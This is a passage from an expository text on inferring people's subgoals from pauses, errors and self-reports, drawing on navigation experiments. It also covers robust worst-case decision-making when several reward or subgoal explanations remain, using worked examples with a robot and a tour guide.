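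Pauses would help if we knew what caused them. If Ana hesitated exactly when she chose an option, she would pause between consecutive anticlockwise turns three times as often under the uneven explanation as under the even one. But she might also pause because the kettle is heavy. Correa and colleagues found that people moved more slowly at places they later named as subgoals, but this analysis was unplanned, the experiment wasn't designed to measure timing, and the theory doesn't predict whether people plan before setting out or at each subgoal.

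Mistakes help rule out explanations only when the rival explanations make different predictions about them. In the coffee-making debate, interrupting people, as Botvinick and Bylsma did, was therefore more informative than counting errors between subtasks.

### Asking people about their subgoals

We could also ask Ana. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, used questions and choices to find out how people divide up a task. They calculated which division would make new tasks easiest to learn, then tested whether people used it. In three of their four experiments, people learned their way around an imaginary town to make deliveries. The town had two halves, connected by a bottleneck.

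| People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Choose a site for a bus stop before making deliveries | People chose the two bottleneck locations first 4.4 times as often as the others, adjusted for chance |
| 10 | Name places on the shortest route, or any one place on it | People tended to name the bottleneck first |
| 21 | Say whether a given place is on the shortest route | People answered faster about the bottleneck |
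| 35 | Solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles, some with two equally short solutions | 17 people more often took the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between regions, and 7 more often took the other |

The bus-stop experiment controlled for some simpler explanations. People never saw a map, and every location had three neighbours and came up about equally often in training. But a bus stop at the bottleneck also saves the most steps, so choosing it shows that people understood the layout but doesn't show that they planned their own routes through a subgoal there. Solway and colleagues ran the next two experiments partly because the bus stop might have prompted people to think this way. But in the second, the bottleneck was also a safe answer, since every route between the halves crosses it. The puzzle experiment avoids these problems because it tested what people did when two solutions were equally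 good.

Correa and colleagues used many more layouts. They randomly assigned people to one of 30 networks of eight locations and analysed the 806 who navigated efficiently enough. Each person first made 30 journeys between locations that weren't directly connected, mixed with shorter ones. They then answered two questions about each of ten journeys: which location they would visit along the way, and which they would set as a subgoal, if any. Finally, they chose one location for instant teleportation.

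Across the networks, answers to the first two questions followed almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.98. Answers to each of them correlated less strongly with answers to the teleportation question, at 0.58. People who more often named subgoals had also taken somewhat shorter routes.

To compare answers with behaviour, the researchers looked at journeys that had several shortest routes and that people had both made and answered questions about. If people had chosen among these routes at random, their routes would have included the subgoals they later named 70.5% of the time. Their actual routes included them 75.4% of the time. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it is only about a sixth of the gap between random choice and perfect agreement.

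The true connection may be stronger than measured, because people answered the questions about subgoals minutes after travelling and were still learning the network as they travelled. The researchers left this gap on purpose, since asking about a subgoal might make people go there. They had also told people that setting subgoals might help, which could have encouraged them to plan this way.

The answers may also describe sensible subgoals rather than ones people had used. The best predictor of the answers was how often a location lies on shortest paths between other locations. Someone who knew the network well could name such a location without having used it as a subgoal. *Learning to Decompose* reports that human-like subgoal preferences also emerge in neural networks that learn to traverse graphs.

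An answer is therefore one more noisy observation. Suppose people name a real subgoal 80% of the time and wrongly name another place on their route 30% of the time. If Ana says that (2,1) was a subgoal, the probability that it was one rises from 50% to 73%. Asking her again would add little if she made the same mistake each time. To estimate these rates, researchers would need cases where they already knew the subgoals, for example because they had assigned them.

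Spoken or written labels can remove some ambiguities if the person gives them accurately while acting. If Ana says "filling the kettle" and later "fetching the tea", her labels show when she changes options and how many kinds of option she distinguishes. They don't show whether she stopped an option and immediately chose it again, unless she announces every choice. A comment such as "I'm filling the kettle to make tea" adds information only about the levels she mentions. We can't tell from labels alone whether she follows a routine because she likes it or because it is familiar.

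### Acting when several explanations remain

If no further evidence is available, an assistant can keep all the surviving explanations and look for an action that does acceptably well under each. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this approach for rewards. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of rewards consistent with the evidence and $L(r,x)$ the loss from choosing $x$ if the true reward is $r$. They choose

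$$x^*\in\arg\min_x\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r,x)$$

which is the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Most existing methods instead pick one reward from the set and act as if it were true.

The same rule works for lists of subgoals. Suppose Ana asks a robot to walk from (2,0) to (3,0) for her, and the robot doesn't know which of the four lists is hers. Each move adds 1 to a route's penalty, and each missed subgoal adds 10. The table shows how much higher each route's penalty is than that of the best route for Ana's actual list.

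| Ana's subgoals besides the corner | Visit neither | Visit only (1,0) | Visit only (2,1) | Visit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1,0) | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Worst case | 16 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Visiting both tiles is the robust choice because it wastes at most four moves, which happens if Ana cares about neither tile. A robot that picked one of the four lists arbitrarily could lose as much as 16. If the penalty for each missed subgoal were only 3, the robot should instead visit neither tile, because its loss would be at most 2.

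Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. In their example, the task is to estimate how strongly a simulated person prefers one way of driving to another. Given six pieces of evidence, the possible answers range from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrarily chosen reward could give an answer wrong by 1.64. The true value was 0.39. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, even the robust estimate does not show which way of driving the person prefers.

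The rule uses no probabilities, so it gives the least plausible explanation as much influence as the most plausible one. If the observer allows every planner and every reward, each action is disastrous under some explanation and the guarantee becomes useless. Finding the robust choice can also be hard, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles only some kinds of task and evidence.

When the worst case is unacceptable, the assistant needs more evidence, but perhaps not enough to identify a single explanation. The question-asking method of Tulli and colleagues stops as soon as one plan would satisfy every list of subgoals that is still possible, or when the subgoals already confirmed can't all be achieved. Suppose the tourist on the way to the art museum has time for the river or the city centre but not both, and the four possible lists are equally likely. The guide first asks about the river.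 If the answer is no, the guide can stop, because a route through the centre will satisfy the tourist whether or not the centre is on the list. If the answer is yes, the guide has to ask about the centre too. On average, this takes 1.5 questions, compared with two to learn the tourist's exact list.
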